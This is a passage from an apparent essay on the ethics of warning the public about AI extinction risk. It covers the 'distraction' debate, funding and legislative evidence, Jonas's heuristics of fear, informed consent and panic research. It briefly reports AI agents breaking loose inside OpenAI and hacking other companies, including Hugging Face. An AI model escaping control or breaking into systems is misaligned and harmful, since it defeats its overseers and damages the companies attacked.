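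These experiments are the best evidence on the public-concern version of the argument, and they count heavily against it, though they leave a critic some room to object. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public in September 2026 had weeks of extinction stories. The control group also read nothing, so comparing it with the existential group shows the effect of reading about extinction instead of reading no AI news. For an editor deciding whether to give a front-page slot to extinction or to, say, a wrongful arrest, the better comparison is with people who read about present harms.

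Ratings also don't require participants to choose between risks. A participant can rate extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten each, but she has limited time to give to either. The researchers asked some participants to rank the risks, which does force a choice, and to sign a petition, but the published article bases its case on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, says that the result weighs against a simple version of the distraction claim for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

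### Searches, grants and researchers

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for evidence on those institutional questions in late 2023. He noticed that critics kept claiming that talk of extinction drained attention and resources from present harms, while defenders claimed the opposite, and hardly anyone on either side had checked. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies partly on his analysis.

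Grunewald used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in fourteen other topics, people and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. People who campaign about present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the alarm of spring 2023 as before it. Grunewald called the search evidence weak because something he hadn't measured, such as a big court case, could have affected several of these searches at once.

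He compared grants made before and after that spring. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, rose by about two-thirds. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

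Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that playing down existing harms shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The grants show that her own organisation had not lost out on funding by then. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have chosen the August grants before the alarm could affect its decision. ChatGPT had also made every kind of AI work more fashionable, and the grants might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction.

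Grunewald's figures end in 2023, and later research on the two fields covers researchers more than funding. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom. More than 80% of collaborations stay within AI safety, which here means work on advanced systems and existential risk, or within AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. A handful of researchers provide most of the links between the fields, and people in both say there is too little investment. Because the fields are so separate, a new project on catastrophe is unlikely to pull many people off an existing project on bias. The separation may also increase competition for funding, since a foundation will find few projects that serve both purposes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) says that funding heavily influences the split, but leaves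 how it does so to future research.

Even the name of a field could divert money from research on present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes and argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others. If a government funded an institute for "AI safety" and its staff understood the phrase in the catastrophic sense, a researcher who studies faulty medical software might not qualify for its grants, even though nobody had decided that patients mattered less. This is the most believable way for alarm to reduce funding for such research, but nobody has yet measured how much money it diverts.

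### Lawmakers' time

The record in 2023 was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence for the critics. The organisers had explained beforehand that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms.

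Some lawmakers shared the critics' concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material.

*Regulating AI* (2026) provides newer evidence from American states. It compares the risks that state AI committees wrote about with the risks covered in research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers. The most striking difference was over AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the papers and none of the committee reports. The reports show no sign that talk of a takeover was using up the committees' time. However,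 the study came out in July 2026, two months before Coxon's posts.

State lawmakers also kept working on labels for AI-generated content, which the pause letter and its critics had both supported in 2023. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found 43 legislative documents on the subject: 32 from 18 American states, ten federal bills and the European Union's AI Act. Seven of the 43 became law, including two from California but no federal bills.

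In September 2025 California also required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and New York passed a similar law that December, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California has therefore legislated on both present harms and catastrophic risks, which rules out the crudest form of the distraction argument, that lawmakers who take up catastrophe can do nothing else. We can't tell from this whether California would have passed a third labelling law if nobody had been worried about catastrophe.

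September 2026 was a harder test, because the alarm reached Congress all at once. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat three days after Coxon's resignation: "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why lawmakers were panicking when they could use existing laws. They also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. If lawmakers were neglecting existing laws, that is a failing, but they may have been doing so before September, in which case the panic didn't cause the neglect.

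### Whether the worries compete

Defenders of alarm often go further and say that worries about AI reinforce one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that telling people about a new way in which something is dangerous usually makes its other dangers seem greater.

Mowshowitz overstates the Zurich results when he takes them as clear evidence that existential headlines raise concern about present harms. Only the February rise survived the correction for multiple tests, and the evidence that concern did not fall is better than the evidence that it rose. He grants that a fixed budget for reducing harm forces a choice and that political attention can be limited, but he suspects that any damage is to efforts against existential risk. He says the quarrel over AI ethics has made "safety" such a toxic word in the Trump administration that officials stop listening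 before anyone can explain the existential risk.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had dropped it more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect of alarm on individual opinions from its effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought the feared harm had occurred in neither case. Since Biden's order, he said, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

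The argument that the two causes help each other also applies to policy. Brauner and Chan made an early version of it in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023, arguing that tackling AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. How far this is true depends on the policy. A rule that companies must secure their systems and report serious incidents would help against fraud this year and might help against a loss of control later. Other measures would address only one of the two concerns. A ban on police use of face recognition would do nothing about superintelligence, and a pause in training larger models would not have stopped the use in Detroit of the software that misidentified Robert Williams. Campaigners for those two measures may well compete for the same politicians' support.

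### Room on the agenda

The critics' best reply to the Zurich experiments is that legislatures have limited room on their agendas, even if voters can worry about many things at once. A committee has a fixed number of hearing days, a small staff to draft bills, and a date on which the session ends. Most of the labelling bills that failed did so because they were still pending when the session ended. If Congress passes only one major AI law in a decade, a few months of excitement could determine which harms it covers.

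Grunewald credits a group of critics writing in the magazine *Noema* with explaining how alarm might distract from present harms. They argued that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A senator who sees her colleagues asking about extinction will ask about it too. None of the survey evidence conflicts with this explanation, and the state committee reports conflict with it only for the period before the autumn of 2026.

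Congress has limited time, but an hour spent on superintelligence could replace an hour on farm subsidies rather than one on deepfakes. Alarm might even lead Congress to spend more time on AI overall, as Narayanan's account of the two camps suggests. To test whether alarm displaces work on present harms, researchers could compare Congress's hearings and bills on fraud, deepfakes and discrimination in the year before Coxon's posts with those in the year after. Ideally, they would make the same comparison for a legislature where the posts drew less attention.

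Proving that alarm displaced other work would not settle whether the displacement was bad. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction drew attention away from the real disagreement, which is about how large the risks are. Nobody would let a Mayan doomsday prophecy into a policy debate, he wrote, however good the prophet's proposals. And nobody complains when a fire alarm interrupts a budget meeting in a building that is on fire. Bender and Hanna believe p(doom) rests on fantasy, so for them any time Schumer's forum spent on it was wasted, but someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the danger could reasonably think the senators should have spent more.

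## The case for warning people even when it frightens them

Defenders of alarm accept that it frightens people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares could hardly deny it after calling their bestselling 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case for warning people anyway rests on four arguments, some of which philosophers developed with other dangers in mind:

- The unpleasantness of a warning has no bearing on its truth.
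- People have a right to know about a risk that others expose them to, and to object to it.
- When human survival is at stake, a bad forecast deserves more weight than a good one.
- Much of the responsibility for the distress lies with whoever creates the danger.

### Fear that fits the danger

In *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Ferguson (2025) distinguishes fear that fits the danger from fear that is expedient, meaning that it helps people get what they are after. Parents who tell a child not to fear the monsters under her bed mean that her fear doesn't fit, because there are no monsters. A diving instructor who tells a student not to panic means that fear isn't expedient, because panicking will make the surface harder to reach even if the danger is real.

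*Rational Sentimentalism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book on the emotions, describes the moralistic fallacy, which is the mistake of assuming that an emotion can't fit its object because feeling it would be wrong. A racist joke may be funny even though people have moral reasons not to laugh. Similarly, a warning about AI may be accurate even if it makes someone miserable for a year.

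Few serious critics of alarm would disagree. Pinker has conceded the point, and *Defeatism as disempowerment*, an essay critical of fear-based approaches to AI, grants that ignoring a risk doesn't make it safe. A critic can accept that the fear is warranted and still object that it does more harm than good. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls this a counterproductivity critique. Her example is William F. Buckley Jr., who told James Baldwin that he agreed the situation was "dastardly" but objected to Baldwin's politics.

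Ferguson lists three ways to answer a critic who calls an emotion counterproductive. One can deny that it is, name a more important goal that it serves, or ask why an emotion's usefulness should matter more than whether it fits the situation. The second answer suits fear of AI best, because the fear may keep a voter awake at night and also lead her to demand safety laws.

None of this shows that anyone should issue a warning. Suppose both pilots on a flight collapse and nobody else aboard can fly. If the passengers knew, their terror would be fitting, but it doesn't follow that the crew should tell them. Showing that they should takes a further argument about what the fear could achieve or what the crew owes the passengers.

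### What anxiety is good for

*The Anxious Mind*, by the philosopher Charlie Kurth (2018), defends anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty", meaning a possible threat or challenge whose outcome is unclear. Anxiety is unpleasant, but it makes people more cautious and prompts them to look for information. The neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who has performed more than 400 brain operations, uses his own anxiety to decide when to stop cutting into a tumour. In the eighteenth century John Woolman, later a leading abolitionist, felt uneasy when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but his unease grew until he told his employer he believed slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity.

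Kurth also thinks that anxiety can reflect well on a person. He imagines a woman deciding whether to move her mother into a nursing home. Her mother has Alzheimer's disease and has always dreaded nursing homes. If the woman felt no unease, she would seem disturbingly detached from what was at stake. People judge warnings about AI in a similar way. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction in the tone of someone sharing a fun fact.

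Kurth himself points out some of the limits of his defence. He cites a review that found that anxiety mostly harms performance when people are being evaluated. He also distinguishes the emotion of anxiety, which is about something in particular, from an anxious mood, which is vague and doesn't directly prompt specific precautions. A student who feels general dread after months of headlines may have the mood without the useful emotion.

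Marsh, Woolman and the daughter also each have a decision to make. Marsh can put down his instruments, but the bus driver who reads about superintelligence has no such control over AI. Kurth's account therefore gives good support to alarming engineers, executives and legislators, but weaker support to alarming everyone, unless public unease leads people to question candidates or press for new laws.

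### The right to know and to object

Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, accuses the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon implies that they are risking other people's lives by building something dangerous. Someone may take a large risk with her own life, but if she risks her neighbours' lives, they have a claim to hear about it and to try to stop her, even if the news upsets them.

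Medicine has a well-developed version of this principle. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her of a roughly one-in-ten chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities. The obstetrician had not mentioned the risk because the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small and because she believed most women would ask for a caesarean if told. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant.

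The court allowed an exception, once known as therapeutic privilege. A doctor may withhold information if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. She may not use the exception to steer the patient away from a choice she thinks unwise. By this standard, someone who wants to keep a danger from the public needs evidence that telling people would seriously harm them, not just a prediction that it would upset them. Researchers have looked for this kind of evidence in patients told of a genetic risk.

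The comparison with medicine works only in part. A doctor's duty to disclose comes from proposing the treatment, so the equivalent duty in AI falls on the companies building the systems and doesn't oblige worried academics to speak publicly. A doctor can also ask how much a patient wants to hear and choose a good moment, whereas a viral post reaches everyone in the same form, including children and people with anxiety disorders. But individuals can't opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. They can only object to it together, which strengthens the case for telling the public.

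People also can't object to what companies haven't told them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien made this complaint in their September 2026 article, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. According to their timeline, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, but OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of that month. The public learned in August that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. This is a strong argument for disclosing incidents, but a weaker one for publicly predicting extinction, because such predictions describe what someone expects rather than what a company knows and has withheld.

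### Why the right does not cover exaggeration

Montgomery needed to know her actual risk. If the obstetrician had told her that her baby would certainly die, she would have been no better able to choose. A right to be warned is therefore a reason to correct exaggerated warnings as well as to issue accurate ones.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) shows how people can exaggerate a warning as they repeat it. Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If people leave out "could", a possibility becomes a deadline. Davila Montenegro adds that someone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 still needs separate arguments that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then wipe out humanity, all by the same year. He doesn't think people can simply guess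 a probability for each step and multiply them, because the uncertainties may be linked.

Even a hostile reader can treat a forecast as a deadline. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) discusses "AI 2027", a scenario co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander in which a superintelligent AI exterminates people. Pinker notes that its authors called 2027 the most likely year, and jokes that this is about six weeks away, as if they had expected extinction by then. But in the passage he quotes from the scenario, the killing happens in mid-2030. He adds that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, which a reader who saw only the title wouldn't know.

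A different criticism of Coxon's own wording is that it suggests a consensus. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Hubinger believes this, but Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun do not. "Many of the people building AI" would have been just as alarming and easier to defend.

### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas was thinking mainly of environmental destruction when he wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that older ethics dealt with actions whose effects didn't reach far, but that modern technology has given people the power to end human life, and their ability to predict the results hasn't kept up. One of the book's headings gives his rule for such cases as "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis". Claremont Review of Books' *Technology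 Philosophy and Faith* quotes the principle behind this rule, that humanity's existence must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action".

Suppose one group of experts expects superintelligence to cure most diseases, another expects it to kill everyone, and nobody can tell which group is right. Under Jonas's rule, governments should act on the second forecast, because people can later correct too much caution but cannot recover from extinction. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) makes a similar point in the title of his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*.

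Jonas also thought that people have a duty to make themselves afraid. Ferguson explains that people readily fear for themselves and their children but feel little for strangers who aren't born yet, so Jonas wanted them to imagine the harm to future generations until it moved them. Jonas called this the "heuristics of fear", and described fear as "an extremely useful first word" in moral thinking but not the last one. Aristotle had similarly advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem near so that citizens would stay on guard.

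This duty applies less clearly to AI if the danger is near. Jonas wrote that ordinary fear "can do the job" where the consequences are close enough to hit people themselves. Coxon and Hubinger are talking about the next few years. If they are right about the timing, people need accurate information more than help imagining the distant future.

A common objection is that Jonas's rule can justify any alarm. Someone can invent a story in which almost any new technology ends the world, and if the bad forecast always takes priority, no amount of evidence for the good one will help. The usual reply is to set a minimum standard of plausibility. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares his approach to NASA's. Engineers planning a space mission study failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without first proving that any of them will happen. This standard is sensible,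 but it changes the rule, because someone now has to judge which disasters are plausible, and that is exactly what people disagree about with AI. Bales also asks only for further exploration, which is a much smaller demand than a pause.

Another objection is that holding back AI may be dangerous too. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, an online tool based on a book called *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, presents a pause as delaying safe superintelligence, which could protect people from other existential risks such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. With one group of settings, its pause scenario gives a 99.7% chance of doom from AI alone. That figure is worth little as a forecast because most of it comes from the makers' assumptions. They assume that a pause would drive development into twelve secret laboratories, each with a 38% chance of causing doom, and that all twelve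 must succeed for people to be saved. For open development, they assume that a single success would be enough.

But the objection doesn't depend on the calculator. If going ahead and holding back could each end in catastrophe, Jonas's rule gives no way to choose between the two bad forecasts. Cass Sunstein makes the same objection to precautionary rules in general. A defender of Jonas can reply that the two dangers aren't equal, since people have lived with nuclear weapons for decades and have never lived with superintelligence. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make less important.

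Ferguson also objects that Jonas never said whether the duty to fear applies to children or how much fear anyone should feel, and that he gave little guidance on how to keep it from turning into despair, exhaustion or denial. Jonas was also willing to accept temporary limits on freedom for the sake of survival, and doubted that democracy was well suited to the task. His position therefore conflicts with the argument from a right to know, which treats people as able to judge a danger for themselves, whereas Jonas wanted to frighten them into making the right decision.

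### Who is responsible for the distress

Suppose a worker at a chemical plant tells the neighbours that a valve is corroded and the owners won't replace it, and the neighbours sleep badly for weeks. It would be odd for the owners to complain that the worker had upset people, since they created the danger and could end most of the distress by replacing the valve. Defenders of alarm can make the same argument about Coxon, who wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly". If critics count the public's distress as a harm, they should attribute much of it to the companies.

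This argument also depends on the valve being corroded. If the valve was sound and the worker should have known that, the distress is mostly his doing. Even if he was right, he is still responsible for how he broke the news. Announcing it over a primary school's loudspeakers would have been wrong, whatever the owners had done.

Unlike with the chemical plant, some of the people warning about AI also run the companies building it. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that these leaders aren't giving warnings for profit. They raised the alarm before they had companies to promote, and many did so before they entered the field. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but it also makes them more responsible, because they started building the technology after deciding that it might be deadly. If they stopped warning people but kept building, they would spare the public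 some fear without reducing the danger.

### How advocates defend their own warnings

Soares argued in 2025 that people should say what they believe about the dangers of AI "loudly and often". In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a bigger worry.

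Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for comments on their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and he admits that his evidence is filtered in some ways. The praise shows that some influential people will take a blunt warning seriously, but it isn't evidence of how the warning affects a nervous teenager.

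His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it thought a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill's mildness had made politicians suspicious, because nobody who really feared extinction would ask for annual reports. He acknowledges that the veto fits both explanations.

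Soares favours speaking plainly but without anger or arrogance, and he and Yudkowsky don't want people to panic. They write in *Are you saying we should panic?*, on their book's website, that society didn't survive fascism or the Cold War by panicking. They ask for "level heads, and mature communication", and say that violence would make the international cooperation they want harder. In effect, they distinguish fitting fear from useful fear, as Ferguson does. Still, some people will probably panic if a writer tells them that everyone will die, even if he also advises them not to.

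### How much fear fits when experts disagree

All four arguments are stronger if the danger is large, and experts disagree widely about its size. The table gives some estimates from 2026 alongside Alexander's. Wennerberg quotes the estimates by Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, and Pinker cites Alexander's range to dispute it.

| Person | What might happen | Estimated chance |
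|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | An AI doomsday | 0% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Above 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris | Within a year, problems with misaligned AI leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | Maybe 20% |
| Scott Alexander | AI wipes out humanity | 20% to 33% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |

These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Shlegeris gives a higher figure than Hubinger for a much shorter period, but his includes major wars and other disasters that most people would survive. The best evidence from a larger group is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

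If a surgeon told patients that an optional operation had a one-in-ten chance of killing them, most would be afraid, and few people would call them irrational. The surgeon can base that number on earlier operations, but researchers estimating the risk from superintelligence have no earlier cases to count. Their estimates could be far too high or far too low, so nobody can say precisely how much fear is warranted.

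Kurth's account of anxiety helps a little here. He describes anxiety as a response to uncertainty, so a person doesn't need to settle on a probability before some unease makes sense. Informed disagreement about whether AI will kill everyone is a reason to be uneasy, but not to feel certain of doom. Chollet's acquaintances who stopped saving for retirement went well beyond what the evidence supported.

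People can also favour caution without sharing the fear. The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, thinks that forecasters treat the physical world too much like a chessboard, where the cleverer player always finds a way to win. He argues that even a superintelligence would need years to move enough material for a machine civilisation, and would struggle to prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. Yet he says he isn't arguing against understanding AI better before developing it much further.

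## The case for warning in calmer and more practical terms

Some people take a position between the critics of alarm and its defenders. They think the danger may be real and the public should hear about it, but that those who give the warning should try to limit the distress it causes. They disagree about how to do this. Some would talk about nearer and more concrete harms instead of extinction. Others would still warn of extinction but also explain how uncertain it is, when it might happen and what people can do. A few concentrate on looking after the people who hear the warning, especially young people.

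A calmer tone may not be enough. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) says that AI leaders must be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", and she quotes Dario Amodei's call for "sober, fact-based" discussion. Yet her first example of an apocalyptic narrative is a blog post in which Anthropic called for slower development to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems". That wording is already fairly sober. If it is still too frightening, the problem is its content, and a calmer tone won't help much.

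### Talking about jobs and children instead

The best-developed case for talking about something other than extinction comes from campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't moved the public to act. They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so struggle to picture how fast AI might improve, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

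The team wrote eighteen messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

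Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, existential risk came fourth out of six, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The ranking helps a campaigner choose between topics, but the least compelling of the four themes may still be persuasive. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a senator, and the winning theme might not lead people to do either. In the team's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The campaigners also wrote the messages themselves, with only three per theme, so a weak set about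 extinction could have produced the same result.

Avoidance of death explains the result poorly. Weapons of mass destruction kill people too, and the focus groups kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, yet both subjects did better than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that many people found extinction implausible or remote. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 were that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and many people thought other threats were more imminent.

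Part of the argument is also out of date. The campaigners wrote that attempts to mobilise people around catastrophe had failed, which was a fair reading in November 2025. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's posts led members of Congress to demand urgent action within days. But by then AI agents had broken into real companies, so the danger was less abstract than when the team ran its test.

The campaigners worry about existential risk themselves, and they want enough public pressure to create what they call "policy demand", not to calm people. They hope, for example, that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that the pressure might instead produce only parental controls.

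Concrete warnings are an odd remedy if the concern is wellbeing. A father who never thinks about superintelligence may lie awake worrying about the chatbot his daughter confides in. The team didn't measure distress, so its results can't show that concrete warnings hurt people less. Such warnings may well hurt more, because the campaigners chose these subjects for their emotional force.

### Keeping the full warning and adding a remedy

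A second set of tests used messages that still mentioned catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

In July participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, the full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face came out, and the researchers replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of it. Participants who had earlier heard fearmongering were now hearing about a real event. The new script began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then covered the break-in, future catastrophes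 and regulations, in that order. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The firm gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the break-in alone. Still, the result fits the idea that people had doubted the danger rather than avoided thinking about it.

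Participants in the July groups supported the six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Critics of alarm can ask why anyone needs to frighten voters if they will back safeguards anyway. Defenders can answer that agreeing with a policy in a focus group is easy, and that politicians respond to what voters care about most. They can also argue that people have a right to know about the danger even if they would support the policies without knowing.

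The regulations at the end of the script matter for wellbeing because they may give listeners some efficacy, the belief that something can be done about a threat and that they can do it. American communication scholars who study earthquake warnings give similar advice. In an article summarised by PreventionWeb, they say the public should receive clear, timely information about the risk together with the actions that would protect them. But a remedy reassures only people who believe in it. Some of the liberals in the August groups expected companies to break the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

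A warning about AI along these lines might read: "Some researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Others put it near zero, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. Congress is considering new safety rules, and you can tell your representative what you think of them." This is about as short as a social media post, includes the disagreement among experts and gives people something small they can do.

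Such a warning would still frighten people. Many participants in the August groups were horrified by the break-in, even though it involved no deaths. Including the uncertainty, with a range from zero to above 10%, could make things worse for some listeners because, as Charlie Kurth argues, anxiety is a response to uncertainty.

### Looking after the listeners

The remaining approach keeps the warning mostly the same and focuses on the people who hear it. In an article about young people and AI anxiety for Community Foundations of Canada, Tveit and Valdez say that overstating a catastrophe can be as harmful as playing down the risks, because it either paralyses young people or makes them stop listening. They quote a mental health guide's advice to "stay informed but not alarmed".

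Tveit and Valdez recommend that schools teach how AI works, what its limits are and which jobs it may change. Parents would get some teaching too, so that they can answer questions. Young people would have counselling and peer support, and a say in decisions about AI, for example through a student committee that helps write the school's rules on AI tools. Tveit and Valdez base this last idea on climate anxiety, where they say taking action tends to reduce helplessness.

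Much of this is sensible, and a school could do it without taking a position on extinction. But the article reports no test of the measures on anxious students, so it is unclear whether they relieve fear of catastrophe. Teaching the facts about AI will calm a teenager who believes that her phone is plotting against her. It may not calm one who fears superintelligence, since the facts she finds will include Evan Hubinger's estimate. A seat on a committee about homework gives her some control over homework, but that may not reassure her if she expects AI to kill her family by 2030.

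Campaign groups and AI safety organisations have a similar duty towards their own members, who hear more about catastrophe than almost anyone. People on PauseAI's chat server have written about grief and lost sleep. These groups are better placed than a school to give people a sense of efficacy, because their members can write to legislators or work on the technical problem. They also have a conflict of interest, because a frightened volunteer may work harder for a while, and an organiser who believes time is short will find it hard to tell her to take a month off. Sound advice would have to put her health ahead of the campaign. It would include seeing a doctor if she can't sleep, keeping up friendships outside the movement and continuing to save for retirement. Members can follow this advice without believing that the danger is any smaller.

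### The fear of public panic

The main objection to softer warnings is that they mislead people, and that those who soften them overestimate how badly the public will react. Officials have often kept quiet for fear of panic. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the utility's representatives didn't tell the public, or even government officials, how serious things were because they wanted to limit "panic and concern" (Clarke, *Panic*, 2002). In 2020 President Trump said he had played down COVID-19 because he didn't want to create panic. Public health experts replied that societies rarely panic, and that fear spreads when people don't have enough information (Global Health NOW, *Do Societies Panic?*, 2020).

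Sociologists have decades of evidence on the first point. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told Clarke that he would struggle to cite more than a very few marginal cases of panic from nearly 700 field studies. At the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, 165 people died trying to escape a fire in 1977. Most of the guests queued calmly at the exits, and few behaved selfishly even when the smoke reached them. Clarke concludes that more people would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner.

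Reports of panic can also be wrong. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes a Swedish radio programme that presented a fictitious nuclear accident as news. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. When researchers surveyed the audience, fewer than 10% had believed the story at all, fewer than 1% had reacted to it, and nobody had fled.

This research refutes the idea that a frank warning about AI would set off chaos. It does much less to answer the wellbeing argument, which is about despair and sleeplessness. Disaster researchers mostly study what people do in the minutes and hours around an emergency, and Clarke grants that people in earthquakes feel terror. In a note on John Hersey's book about Hiroshima, he remarks that resignation and depression were more common there than panic. Quarantelli adds that people flee when they see a chance of escape, while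 those who think they are completely trapped don't panic. Someone who believes nothing can stop superintelligence is closer to being trapped, so we could infer little about her feelings from her calm behaviour. In *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes between fleeing danger and the widespread anxiety people feel about the state of the world, and says that scientists have studied the anxiety too little.

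### Reassurance at L'Aquila

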